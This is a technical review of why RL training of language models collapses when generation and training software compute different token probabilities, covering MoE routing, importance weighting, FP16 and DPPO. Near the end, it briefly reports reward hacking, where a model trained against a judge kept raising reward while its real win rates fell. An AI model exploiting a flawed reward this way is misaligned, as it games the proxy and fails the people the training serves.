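The two programs add numbers in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the low-level routines that run on the processor. The order can also change within one program. A generation server handles a varying number of requests at once, and the batch size can affect which kernel runs or how it splits a sum. Batch-invariant kernels keep the order fixed, but they are slower, so developers often leave them off. The programs may also round at different points, with one keeping an intermediate result in 32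 bits while the other rounds it to 16 bits.

Sampling settings and tokenisation can cause mismatches even when the arithmetic agrees. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability. A token with probability 0.45 is then drawn half the time, but the training software still computes its probability as 0.45. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how to correct this by recording which tokens the sampler excluded and excluding them in training too. Li and colleagues, who split the gap in log-probability into software and staleness parts, add that converting an answer to text and back can divide it into different tokens. Passing the token numbers directly to the training software avoids this.

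The disagreement barely affects most tokens. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B continued "The problem states" with "that", which the generation software ranked as most probable. With the same weights, the training software gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a blank line. The two programs gave almost identical probabilities for the surrounding words.

### Small errors can select different experts

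Rounding errors matter more in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called *experts*, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of these spots, with scores of 1.501 and 1.500, an error of 0.002 can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, which affects all later layers.

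Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this disagreement on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then ran the answers through Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Tokens whose probabilities in SGLang and Megatron differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in Qwen3-8B, a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

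### Splitting the ratio

The total importance ratio is the product of a software factor and a staleness factor. The software factor compares the token probabilities that the two programs compute at the sampler's weights. The staleness factor compares the probabilities that the training software computes at the current weights and at the sampler's weights. Suppose the generation software draws a token with probability 0.40, and the training software computes 0.50 at the same weights and 0.55 after some updates. The software factor is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, the staleness factor is 0.55/0.50 = 1.10, and the total ratio is 1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375.

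At the first update on a fresh batch, the staleness factor is 1, but the software factor is still 1.25. Many GRPO systems compute the clipped ratio from the training software's probabilities alone. When the staleness factor reaches 1.10 in a later update, the clip therefore applies only to that 1.10 and not to the software factor. Researchers disagree on whether it should apply to the total ratio instead.

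### Collapse with fresh answers

Liu and colleagues describe four failed GRPO runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to solve problems over several turns with tools, sampling 16 answers to each of 64 problems per training step. Some runs used all 1,024 answers for one update, and others split them into four updates of 256 answers each. All four runs improved steadily before their gradients suddenly exploded and the reward collapsed.

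The usual fixes did not help. Runs with fresh answers also failed, so staleness could not be the whole explanation, and the researchers began to suspect a mismatch between the generation and training software. The four runs do not prove this because none of them used matching software.

Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of the mismatch by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a generation program they wrote whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch and without clipping. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534. The runs differed only in their generation software, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin training.

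### The Qwen team's experiments

Zheng and colleagues at Qwen studied how much correction a mixture-of-experts model needs as the number of updates per batch grows. They deliberately enlarged the mismatch by generating answers in FP8, an 8-bit format, and training in BF16. They trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 0 or 1. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

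Every update used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 problems. To increase staleness, the researchers sampled 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 answers at a time and split them into two, four or eight mini-batches. Each update took 5 to 6 GPU hours, and the whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

Their algorithm, MiniRL, gives each token the gradient

mask × total ratio × advantage × gradient of the token's log-probability

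The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. The mask is 0 if the advantage is positive and the staleness factor is above 1.27, or if the advantage is negative and the staleness factor is below 0.8. Otherwise it is 1. In the example above, the staleness factor is 1.10, so the mask is 1 and the token gets a weight of 1.375. The researchers capped this weight at 5. Unlike the original GRPO, MiniRL includes the software factor and doesn't divide by the length of the answer.

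With one update per batch, the mask has no effect and the weight corrects only for the difference between the generation and training software. With this correction alone, plain MiniRL was stable and scored best. When the researchers removed the correction, entropy fell sharply and training soon collapsed.

With more updates, they also needed *routing replay*, which makes the training software use recorded experts instead of choosing its own. They compared two versions:

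| Version | Experts used in training | Routing differences it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla routing replay (R2) | those the training software chose at the sampler's weights | differences caused by updates |
| Rollout routing replay (R3) | those the generation software chose | differences caused by software and by updates |

The drawback of both versions is that the model learns with experts that its own router might not have chosen. R2 changes nothing at the first update on a batch, because the current weights are still the sampler's weights, but R3 can already change the experts then.

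| Updates per batch | Best setup |
|---|---|
| 1 | software correction alone |
| 2 | software correction, clipping and R2 |
| 4 | software correction, clipping and R3 |
| 8 | software correction, clipping and R3 |

With two or four updates, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was left out. R2 could not keep training stable at the higher levels of staleness. Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3's distortion outweighs its benefit when answers are nearly fresh, and that the benefit outweighs the distortion as answers get older. They did not test this explanation separately.

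Once training was stable, runs with different numbers of updates peaked at similar scores. So extra updates don't always lower final performance, although they did for He and colleagues' dense model. The result comes from one model, one kind of problem and an unusually large mismatch, so the number of updates at which R3 becomes better than R2 may well differ in other settings.

### Truncated importance sampling

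Yao and colleagues' correction, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies each token's ordinary GRPO gradient by

min(software factor, C)

With C = 2, the token in the example gets its full factor of 1.25. If the generation software gave another token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gave it 0.5, the factor would be 500, and TIS would reduce it to 2. Without the cap, a few such tokens could dominate an update, but capping leaves some of the bias in place.

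TIS is easy to add to existing systems, and *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it stabilises training even when the generation software uses heavily compressed weights. But it requires an extra pass to compute the training software's probabilities at the sampler's weights. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that this pass adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

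In several experiments, TIS only delayed the collapse. On a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ma and colleagues saw GRPO collapse at step 60 without TIS and at step 105 with it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that such corrections sometimes only lengthen the stable period. One likely reason is that per-token weights do not correct for the difference in how often the two programs would produce the preceding text.

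### Masking answers with extreme ratios

Developers can instead discard whole answers on which the policies disagree too much. One method multiplies the software factors of all tokens in an answer, drops the answer if the product exceeds a limit and otherwise weights it by the product. This also corrects for the preceding text. But products over thousands of tokens vary so much that learning is slow.

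DeepSeek's rule uses an average, which does not grow with the length of the answer. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, training ignores an answer if both of these conditions hold:

- its advantage is negative;
- the average over its tokens of ln(sampling probability / current probability) is above a threshold δ.

Suppose a below-average answer has three tokens with sampling probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The logarithms of the ratios of sampling to current probability are 0.69, 0.11 and 0, which average 0.27. A threshold of 0.1 would remove the answer because the average exceeds it. If the answer had a positive advantage, it would be kept regardless of the average.

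The sampling probability comes directly from the generation software, so the rule covers both software differences and staleness. DeepSeek reasons that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, but that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek reports that the mask improved stability in some runs that would otherwise have been unstable.

An average can hide a single extreme token. If one token's probability has fallen by a factor of 10,000 in a 1,000-token answer, that token adds only 0.009 to the average. If the answer's advantage were negative, Tian and colleagues' μ-GRPO would drop the answer, while DeepSeek's rule might keep it.

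### Replaying the experts

In rollout routing replay, the generation software saves the list of selected experts for every token and layer. The training software uses this list but computes the experts' relative weights from its own router scores, so the router can still learn. Ma and colleagues found that replay reduced the KL divergence between the two programs from 0.0015 to 0.00075 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The dense Qwen3-8B had a divergence of 0.00064, so routing accounted for nearly all of the mixture-of-experts model's extra mismatch.

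They then trained two versions of the 30B model on mathematics, with one update on each batch of 2,048 answers. The table gives the best average score on four benchmarks during 180 steps.

| Method | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7%, collapse at step 105 | 62.2%, collapse at step 60 |
| GRPO with TIS | 69.2% | 66.2%, collapse at step 105 |
| GRPO with R3 | **70.7%** | **71.8%** |
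| GRPO with both | 69.2% | 70.1% |

Replay also worked with eight updates per batch. Plain GRPO peaked at 48.8% and collapsed at step 120, while GRPO with replay reached 68.1% without collapsing. On software engineering tasks, replay prevented a collapse around step 90 and raised the score from 31.8% to 38.6%.

These results conflict with those of the Qwen team, who saw no benefit from R3 with one update per batch and found that it could not replace the software weight. Zheng and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps and generated in BF16. The number format could explain much of the disagreement, because replay makes both programs use the same experts but doesn't remove the rounding errors of FP8 generation. The Qwen runs would still have needed a correction for those errors.

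Replay may also make little difference when a run is stable anyway. In *Relax* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, R3 reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38%, but the reward followed the same course with and without it. R3 lengthened each step by 1.9% in the Relax system and 32% in verl, although Ma and colleagues measured only 3.45% in their own verl-based version. DeepSeek considers replay crucial for its mixture-of-experts models and has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324.

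### Higher or matching precision

Qi and colleagues traced the mismatch to BF16 and replaced it with FP16, an older 16-bit format. BF16 uses 8 bits for the size of a number and 7 for its digits, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. The next number after 1 in FP16 is about 1.00098, eight times closer to 1 than in BF16. In the addition example, both orders give 1.0059 in FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

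FP16's drawback is its narrow range. Small gradients can round to zero, so the training software multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number. Most training libraries do this automatically. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that values in very large models may still exceed the format's upper limit of about 66,000.

They tested the change on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so training with a sound algorithm should eventually let the model solve nearly all of them. Each run made four updates per batch. The table shows the best training accuracy in verl.

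| Method | Format | Best accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% | collapse |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82% | collapse |
| GRPO with whole-answer masking | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with whole-answer weights | FP16 | **99%** | stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered, and even ordinary GRPO trained well. The answers were up to three updates old in both formats, yet GRPO collapsed only in BF16, so some failures that seem to come from repeated updates may also depend on rounding. Rounding cannot explain everything, since He and colleagues' runs on the same software avoided an early entropy collapse with one update but not with four.

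Using higher precision for generation alone also helped. Qi and colleagues' run with BF16 training and 32-bit generation was fully stable, but generation took almost three times as long.

The two programs can also agree at low precision. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch between FP8 generation and BF16 training grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model, and that using FP8 for both removes the part of the mismatch caused by compression. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, kept BF16 and prevented collapse in four Qwen-family models by making the training software round at the same points as the generation software in three parts of the network. In the runs they studied, aligning only the part that encodes each token's position was enough, even though other differences remained. Where an error occurs may therefore matter more than the total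 mismatch.

### A shift in log-odds

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in the mismatch itself. They express each probability p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and define ε as the training software's log-odds minus the generation software's. The software factor is then exactly

software factor = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

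where p is the training software's probability. The formula alone is not a discovery, because any two probabilities between 0 and 1 differ by some amount in log-odds. The finding is that the typical size of ε hardly depends on how confident the model is. In a mixture-of-experts model, the median stayed at zero and the spread changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied over six orders of magnitude.

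The effect of the same ε on the ratio therefore depends heavily on the token's probability. If e^ε = 10, the software factor is 9.1 for a token with probability 0.10 but only 1.09 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first factor to 2 and leave the second unchanged, although the two programs differ by the same log-odds on both tokens.

*Calibrated importance sampling* (CIS) limits e^ε instead, which gives each token the weight

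min( software factor, 1 + λ(1 − p) )

Yu and colleagues use λ = 2.3. The table shows the effect when e^ε = 10.

| Training probability | Software factor | Weight under TIS with C = 2 | Weight under CIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.10 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.02 |

CIS sets a higher cap for uncertain tokens than for confident ones. For very confident tokens, the cap would be smaller than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, so the method uses a minimum of 0.005 for 1 − p. It doesn't raise small weights, because weights below 1 can't make an update explode. Raising them as well reduced one model's average accuracy from 34.8% to 6.0%.

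They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds each and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop, a rival method, removes tokens whose software factor is outside a fixed interval.

| Model | No correction | FP16 | TIS | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.2% | **34.8%** |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 36.7% | **37.2%** |
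| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 69.0% | **69.9%** |

CIS had the highest average every time, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, similar to the variation between seeds. The Qwen3 model also had little room to improve on GSM8K because it solved 95% of the test problems before training.

FP16 barely helped here, whereas Qi and colleagues found clear gains on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three algorithms. Higher precision makes rounding errors less likely to swap two experts, but it does not guarantee that the generation and training programs choose the same ones. The tasks and training setups also differed, so these results don't show how much FP16 helps mixture-of-experts models in general.

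### Treating the cause or the symptom

Higher precision, matching formats and aligned rounding reduce the disagreement itself, while importance weights and masks only limit its effect on the gradient.

| Repair | What it changes | Cause or symptom |
|---|---|---|
| FP16, matching formats, aligned rounding | the arithmetic | cause |
| Rollout routing replay (R3) | the experts used in training | cause, for routing only |
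| Vanilla routing replay (R2) | expert changes between updates | an effect of staleness, not software |
| TIS and CIS | the weight of each token | symptom |
| DeepSeek's mask | which answers count | symptom |

The distinction also matters after training, because weights and masks correct the gradient for the training software's version of the policy, but users get answers from the generation software. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. Their best BF16 method scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% in FP16, though slow learning may account for part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues found a more direct sign of the problem in the first ten steps of a small run with vLLM. After an update, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved against the sign of their advantage, while with VeXact none had.

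A correction for the symptom is easier to design if the mismatch stays constant. Li and colleagues found that the software part of the mismatch stayed constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps and had not collapsed. In the failing runs reported by Qi and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the mismatch between the programs grew before the collapse. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) attributes such growth in mixture-of-experts models to misassigned credit for individual tokens, which rewards the wrong changes. *Beyond Precision* treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule as the remedy. If these accounts are right, updates can enlarge the software factor as well as the staleness factor.

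The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles, either with an FP8 sampler that received new weights at every step or with a BF16 sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. They compared TIS with *score centring*. When both programs agree, giving every possible next token the same advantage has no effect on average. When they disagree, it pushes the policy towards or away from the sampler, and score centring subtracts that push.

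| Correction | Test accuracy, FP8 sampler | Test accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| TIS | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | **46.5%** | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | **32.0%** |

Training with a matching, fresh sampler also reached 46.5%, so score centring recovered all the performance lost to FP8. It did not fully offset the effect of stale weights. In the stale runs, TIS used the total ratio and so corrected for old weights as well, but even combining it with score centring recovered only part of the lost performance.

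Li and colleagues therefore treat the two factors separately. Their method centres the software part and clips the staleness part. It also refreshes the sampler when the staleness ratios become so uneven that the *effective sample size* falls below half the actual number of tokens. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tokens that would be as informative as the unequally weighted batch. With the stale sampler, the method scored 31.7% on the 0.6B model, about the same as TIS with centring. On Qwen3-1.7B, refreshing the sampler prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

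## Limiting the change in the distribution instead of the ratio

Corrections for software mismatch usually work alongside the ordinary clip, which uses a token's importance ratio to decide whether the policy has moved too far. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit and propose divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which limits how much probability has moved. DPPO trained stably in tests where several other methods collapsed, but the experiments support only part of the argument for it.

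### A large ratio can be a small change

Consider two tokens that could follow the same text:

| Token | Sampling policy | Current policy | Ratio | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Likely | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

If the rare token is in an above-average answer, the clip removes its gradient, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. The likely token's change moves about 19 times as much probability, but its ratio is still just above the lower limit of 0.8, so updates can keep lowering its probability if it is in a below-average answer. The improvement bound depends on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, rather than on the ratio.

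Numerical differences between the generation and training software can also change the ratio. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical weights in both. The ratios were highly volatile for rare tokens, while the total variation distance was much steadier. If the clip uses the sampler's probabilities, these numerical differences alone can therefore remove a rare token's gradient.

### The DPPO mask

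Let D be the divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at a given position, and δ a threshold. DPPO removes the token's gradient if D is above δ and either

- the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or
- the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1.

All other tokens keep their gradient, weighted by the ratio. As with the clip, an update that moves a token's probability back towards its value under the sampling policy is always allowed. The ratio now determines only the direction of the change, and D determines whether it is too large.

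Calculating D exactly would require both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. The *two-outcome* approximation distinguishes only between the sampled token and everything else. If the sampled token has probability q under the sampling policy and p under the current policy, the two measures become

total variation = |p − q|

KL divergence = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

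GRPO already has both of these probabilities. The *top-K* approximation keeps the K most likely tokens under the sampling policy, adds the sampled token if it is not among them, and pools the rest into one outcome. Qi and colleagues used K = 20, the most that vLLM, the generation program, returns. In one run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 training steps.

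Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence, because increases and decreases within a pool cancel. The two-outcome version can even miss a change completely. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of four tokens moved from 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the true divergence was 0.1. The two-outcome version gives 0.1 if the sampler drew one of the first two tokens and 0 if it drew one of the others. This estimate still depends on a single sampled token, but unlike the ratio, it does not divide the change by that token's probability.

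The next table compares how far a token's probability can move before each rule takes effect, with a total variation threshold of 0.2.

| Sampling probability | Clip at 0.8 and 1.2 | Two-outcome DPPO, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00012 | 0 to 0.2001 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 |

DPPO lets the probability ratios of rare tokens change far more than the clip does, but at this threshold it is no stricter with likely tokens. The fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, so it would pass DPPO's test as well as the clip. A total variation threshold of 0.15 would stop it, and so would a KL threshold of 0.05, since the KL divergence is 0.18. Most of the larger total variation runs used a threshold of 0.2, so they test whether the clip is too strict with rare tokens but hardly test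 whether it is too lenient with likely ones.

### Low learning rates do not replace a limit

Qi and colleagues tested whether the small learning rates commonly used for language models, around 10⁻⁶, keep the policy close to the sampler without any limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 problems from the earlier FP16 experiments, nearly all of which a sound algorithm should learn to solve. They sampled eight answers to each of 64 problems per batch and used each batch for four updates. They trained in BF16 to bring out numerical instability.

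| Method | Limit on policy change | Cap on the ratio as a weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | none | none | collapse |
| CISPO | none | 3 | **earlier collapse** |
| MiniRL | clip, from recomputed probabilities | none | collapse |
| MiniRL with truncation | clip, from recomputed probabilities | 3 | **earlier collapse** |
| DPPO, total variation | δ = 0.15 | none | stable |
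| DPPO, KL divergence | δ = 0.05 | none | stable |

Both DPPO versions reached nearly perfect rewards. The mismatch between the generation and training software stayed low under DPPO, but in the failing runs it grew until performance collapsed.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates. This holds for their setup, but whether a trust region is needed depends on the size of the mismatch. In the earlier experiments on the same problems, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered once FP16 had reduced the rounding errors.

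### At most one token update in 200

To find out which updates caused the collapse, Qi and colleagues started from the plain policy gradient and added the smallest mask that would stabilise it. The mask removed a token's gradient only if the answer was below average and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the sampler's value, for example from 0.95 to 0.40.

This was enough to prevent the collapse, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. A mask with a threshold of 0.8 did not prevent it, and neither did a mask that kept the 0.5 threshold but measured the fall from the training software's recomputed probabilities. The reward also became more erratic as the share of these updates rose.

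The masking result is stronger evidence than this correlation, because removing the updates changed the outcome. It doesn't show how the updates cause damage, but Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability can corrupt the model's existing knowledge.

The test also isn't evidence against ratio clipping. Because no probability exceeds 1, one that falls by 0.5 has at least halved, so the ratio is at most 0.5. An ordinary clip with a lower limit of 0.8 would also have removed all these gradients, provided it calculated the ratio from the sampler's own probabilities.

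Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking only the most extreme tokens did not help. The tokens they masked had ratios below 10⁻⁴, so GRPO's weighting had already made those gradients negligible, whereas a token whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40 still has a weight of 0.42. Their answers were also up to 1,023 updates old, compared with three here, so mismatched prefixes probably mattered much more in their experiments.

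### Why truncation made these runs worse

Capping the ratio at 3 made both the plain policy gradient and MiniRL collapse sooner and perform much worse. Qi and colleagues suspect this is because the cap systematically weakens the gradients of rare tokens, which have most of the large ratios. A token with a ratio of 9, for example, gets only a third of its proper weight.

In several earlier experiments, truncated importance sampling delayed collapse instead. Those experiments compared it with GRPO that had no correction for software differences, so even a capped weight was an improvement. In Qi and colleagues' test, the uncapped runs already had the full correction, and the cap removed part of it. Their result does not show that truncation is harmful in general, and in their larger runs they capped the ratio at 5 for every method, including DPPO.

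### Removing the limits for rare tokens

In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping slows learning by restricting updates to rare tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base using GRPO with ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.28, then removed both limits for tokens with a sampling probability below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster. In the run that kept the limits for all tokens, most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15, and many were at high-entropy positions.

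Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit gave a much faster start, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. This fits the earlier finding that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so the effects of removing them partly offset each other. The two-outcome mask also has no lower limit for unlikely tokens. At a threshold of 0.2, a token with a sampling probability below 0.2 can never fall far enough to lose its gradient.

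Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping most often affected in a 4B model. The lists include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also contain "the", "a" and commas. Without knowing how often each token occurs in the answers, we can't tell whether clipping affects reasoning words at a higher rate than other tokens.

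### Measuring from the sampler or from recomputed probabilities

The outcome of any of these rules depends on where the change is measured from. Suppose the generation software gives a token in a below-average answer a probability of 0.90, while the training software computes 0.45 at the same weights and 0.38 after some updates.

| Reference point | Ratio | Fall in probability | Clip at 0.8 | DPPO, δ = 0.15 |
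|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's own probability | 0.42 | 0.52 | removes the gradient | removes the gradient |
| Recomputed probability | 0.84 | 0.07 | keeps it | keeps it |

Qi and colleagues argue for using the sampler's own probabilities as the reference point, because the improvement bound concerns the policy that generated the answers. Their most direct evidence comes from a run in which they changed only the reference point. When they switched the stable KL version of DPPO to recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and the model collapsed. Using the sampler's probabilities also avoids the extra pass that recomputation requires.

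*QaRL* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that measuring from the sampler puts the trust region around the wrong distribution. It applies the limit to the training software's policy and uses a separate weight to correct for the software difference. MiniRL has the same structure, and Zheng and colleagues at Qwen used it to train a much larger model stably.

| | Qi and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
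|---|---|---|
| Model | dense, 1.5B parameters | mixture of experts, 30B parameters |
| Number format | BF16 | FP8 for generation, BF16 for training |
| Training problems | 1,460 | 4,096 |
| Length limit in tokens | 8,000 | 32,768 |
| Answers per update | 128 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Cap on the ratio as a weight | none or 3 | 5 |
| Routing replay | not applicable | needed with two or more updates |

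The size of the initial mismatch can't explain the disagreement, since the Qwen team deliberately made theirs large. But they never compared the two reference points, so their runs show only that recomputed probabilities can work. The runs with one update per batch can't help settle the question, because clipping never takes effect in them.

With four or eight updates, the Qwen runs needed the version of routing replay that also reduces the software mismatch. When that mismatch is smaller, a clip based on recomputed probabilities misses less. Averaging each update over eight times as many answers may also have diluted the harmful gradients. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

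In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong and colleagues tested both reference points on the same 1,460 problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with four updates per batch.

| Generation software | Reference point | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | recomputed | 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partial recovery, near zero after step 1,665 |
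| vLLM | sampler's own | fall to about 0.4 |
| VeXact, no mismatch | both identical | about 0.93 throughout |

Using the sampler's own probabilities prevented the total collapse but not the decline. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to the gradient, which is still computed from the training software's version of the policy rather than the version that generates the answers.

Recomputing the reference also kept a common warning sign from revealing the problem. The estimated KL divergence between the current policy and the recomputed one stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

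Their best correction nevertheless kept the recomputed ratio in the clip. It added a truncated weight for the software difference and discarded answers with a large total mismatch. The corrected run closely tracked the run with VeXact, and this result supports *QaRL*'s idea of correcting the two sources separately. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that using the sampler's own reference increased the measured variance of the ratios, and notes that it does not make the answers fresher.

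*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single limit does not suit both software differences and policy change. Software differences are errors in either direction, so they call for a narrow, symmetric limit. Policy change needs room in the direction that improves the reward. A single limit would either be tight enough to slow learning or loose enough to let the software errors through.

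Separate limits require the probabilities that the training software would compute with the weights that generated the answer. In an asynchronous system, those weights may no longer be available when the answer arrives, and several versions may have generated parts of it. Some systems substitute a policy halfway between the sampler and the current policy, but Guan and colleagues prove that such interpolation only changes the limits on the total ratio. For example, if the substitute's log-probability is halfway between the other two, the ratio of the current policy to the substitute is the square root of the total ratio, so a limit of 1.2 on that ratio is a limit of 1.44 on the total ratio.

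Guan and colleagues trained models to act as customer-service and delivery agents, with a lag of at most three versions. They compared exact old probabilities, recovered from saved weights, with those from whatever version the trainer still had. The table shows average success rates.

| Model and task | Version at hand | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, delivery | 19.6% | 27.3% |
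| Qwen3-30B-A3B, retail | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, delivery | 25.9% | 30.7% |

Saving the old weights took 40 GB of memory for the smaller model and 76 GB for the larger one. A moving average of recent weights gave much of the benefit with a fifth of the memory. These results show that a recomputed reference should come from the right version of the weights. They don't settle the dispute with Qi and colleagues, because they don't include a method that uses a single limit measured from the sampler.

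Together, the experiments favour using the sampler's own probabilities as the reference when one limit has to control the whole mismatch. Recomputed probabilities are a workable reference if something else keeps the software difference small or corrects for it.

### Larger runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO on about 13,000 mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with and without rollout routing replay, and a third time with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already learned to write long solutions. They used each batch for four or eight updates. GRPO's clip and DPPO both used the sampler's probabilities, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the rule for limiting change.

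DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished higher in all five setups. CISPO collapsed on the 30B base model without replay, and GRPO collapsed on the model that already wrote long solutions. GRPO's entropy also became excessively high in every setup. GRPO's upper limit on the ratio was 1.27, and raised upper limits had the same effect on entropy in earlier experiments. On the 30B base model, DPPO without replay outperformed both GRPO and CISPO with replay, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

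The top-20 approximation was no better than the two-outcome one, which needs less computation and so seems sufficient. Performance varied little for total variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 and KL thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15. At a total variation threshold of 0.20, the mask lets the probabilities of likely tokens fall at least as far as GRPO's clip does, so its advantage there must come mainly from allowing larger changes in the probabilities of less likely tokens.

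DPPO also helped when a neural network supplied the reward. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for general conversation and measured how often a judge preferred its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| DPPO | **80.9%** | **79.9%** |

These results are from step 150. By step 450, the reward had risen further but the win rates had fallen, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Keeping the policy close to the sampler at each step does not stop it from exploiting a flawed reward over many steps.

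### A gradual weight instead of an on-off mask

Several of the same researchers soon criticised DPPO's mask. With a threshold of 0.2, a token whose probability has moved by 0.199 keeps its full gradient, while one that has moved by 0.201 loses it entirely. Once a token is past the threshold, nothing in its own gradient brings it back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the mask with a quadratic penalty. This multiplies each token's gradient by

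1 − s × |p − q| / δ

where s is 1 if the update moves the token's probability further from the sampler's and −1 if it moves it back. The table shows the result for a token in an above-average answer with a sampling probability of 0.30 and δ = 0.2.

| Current probability | DPPO | Gradual weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
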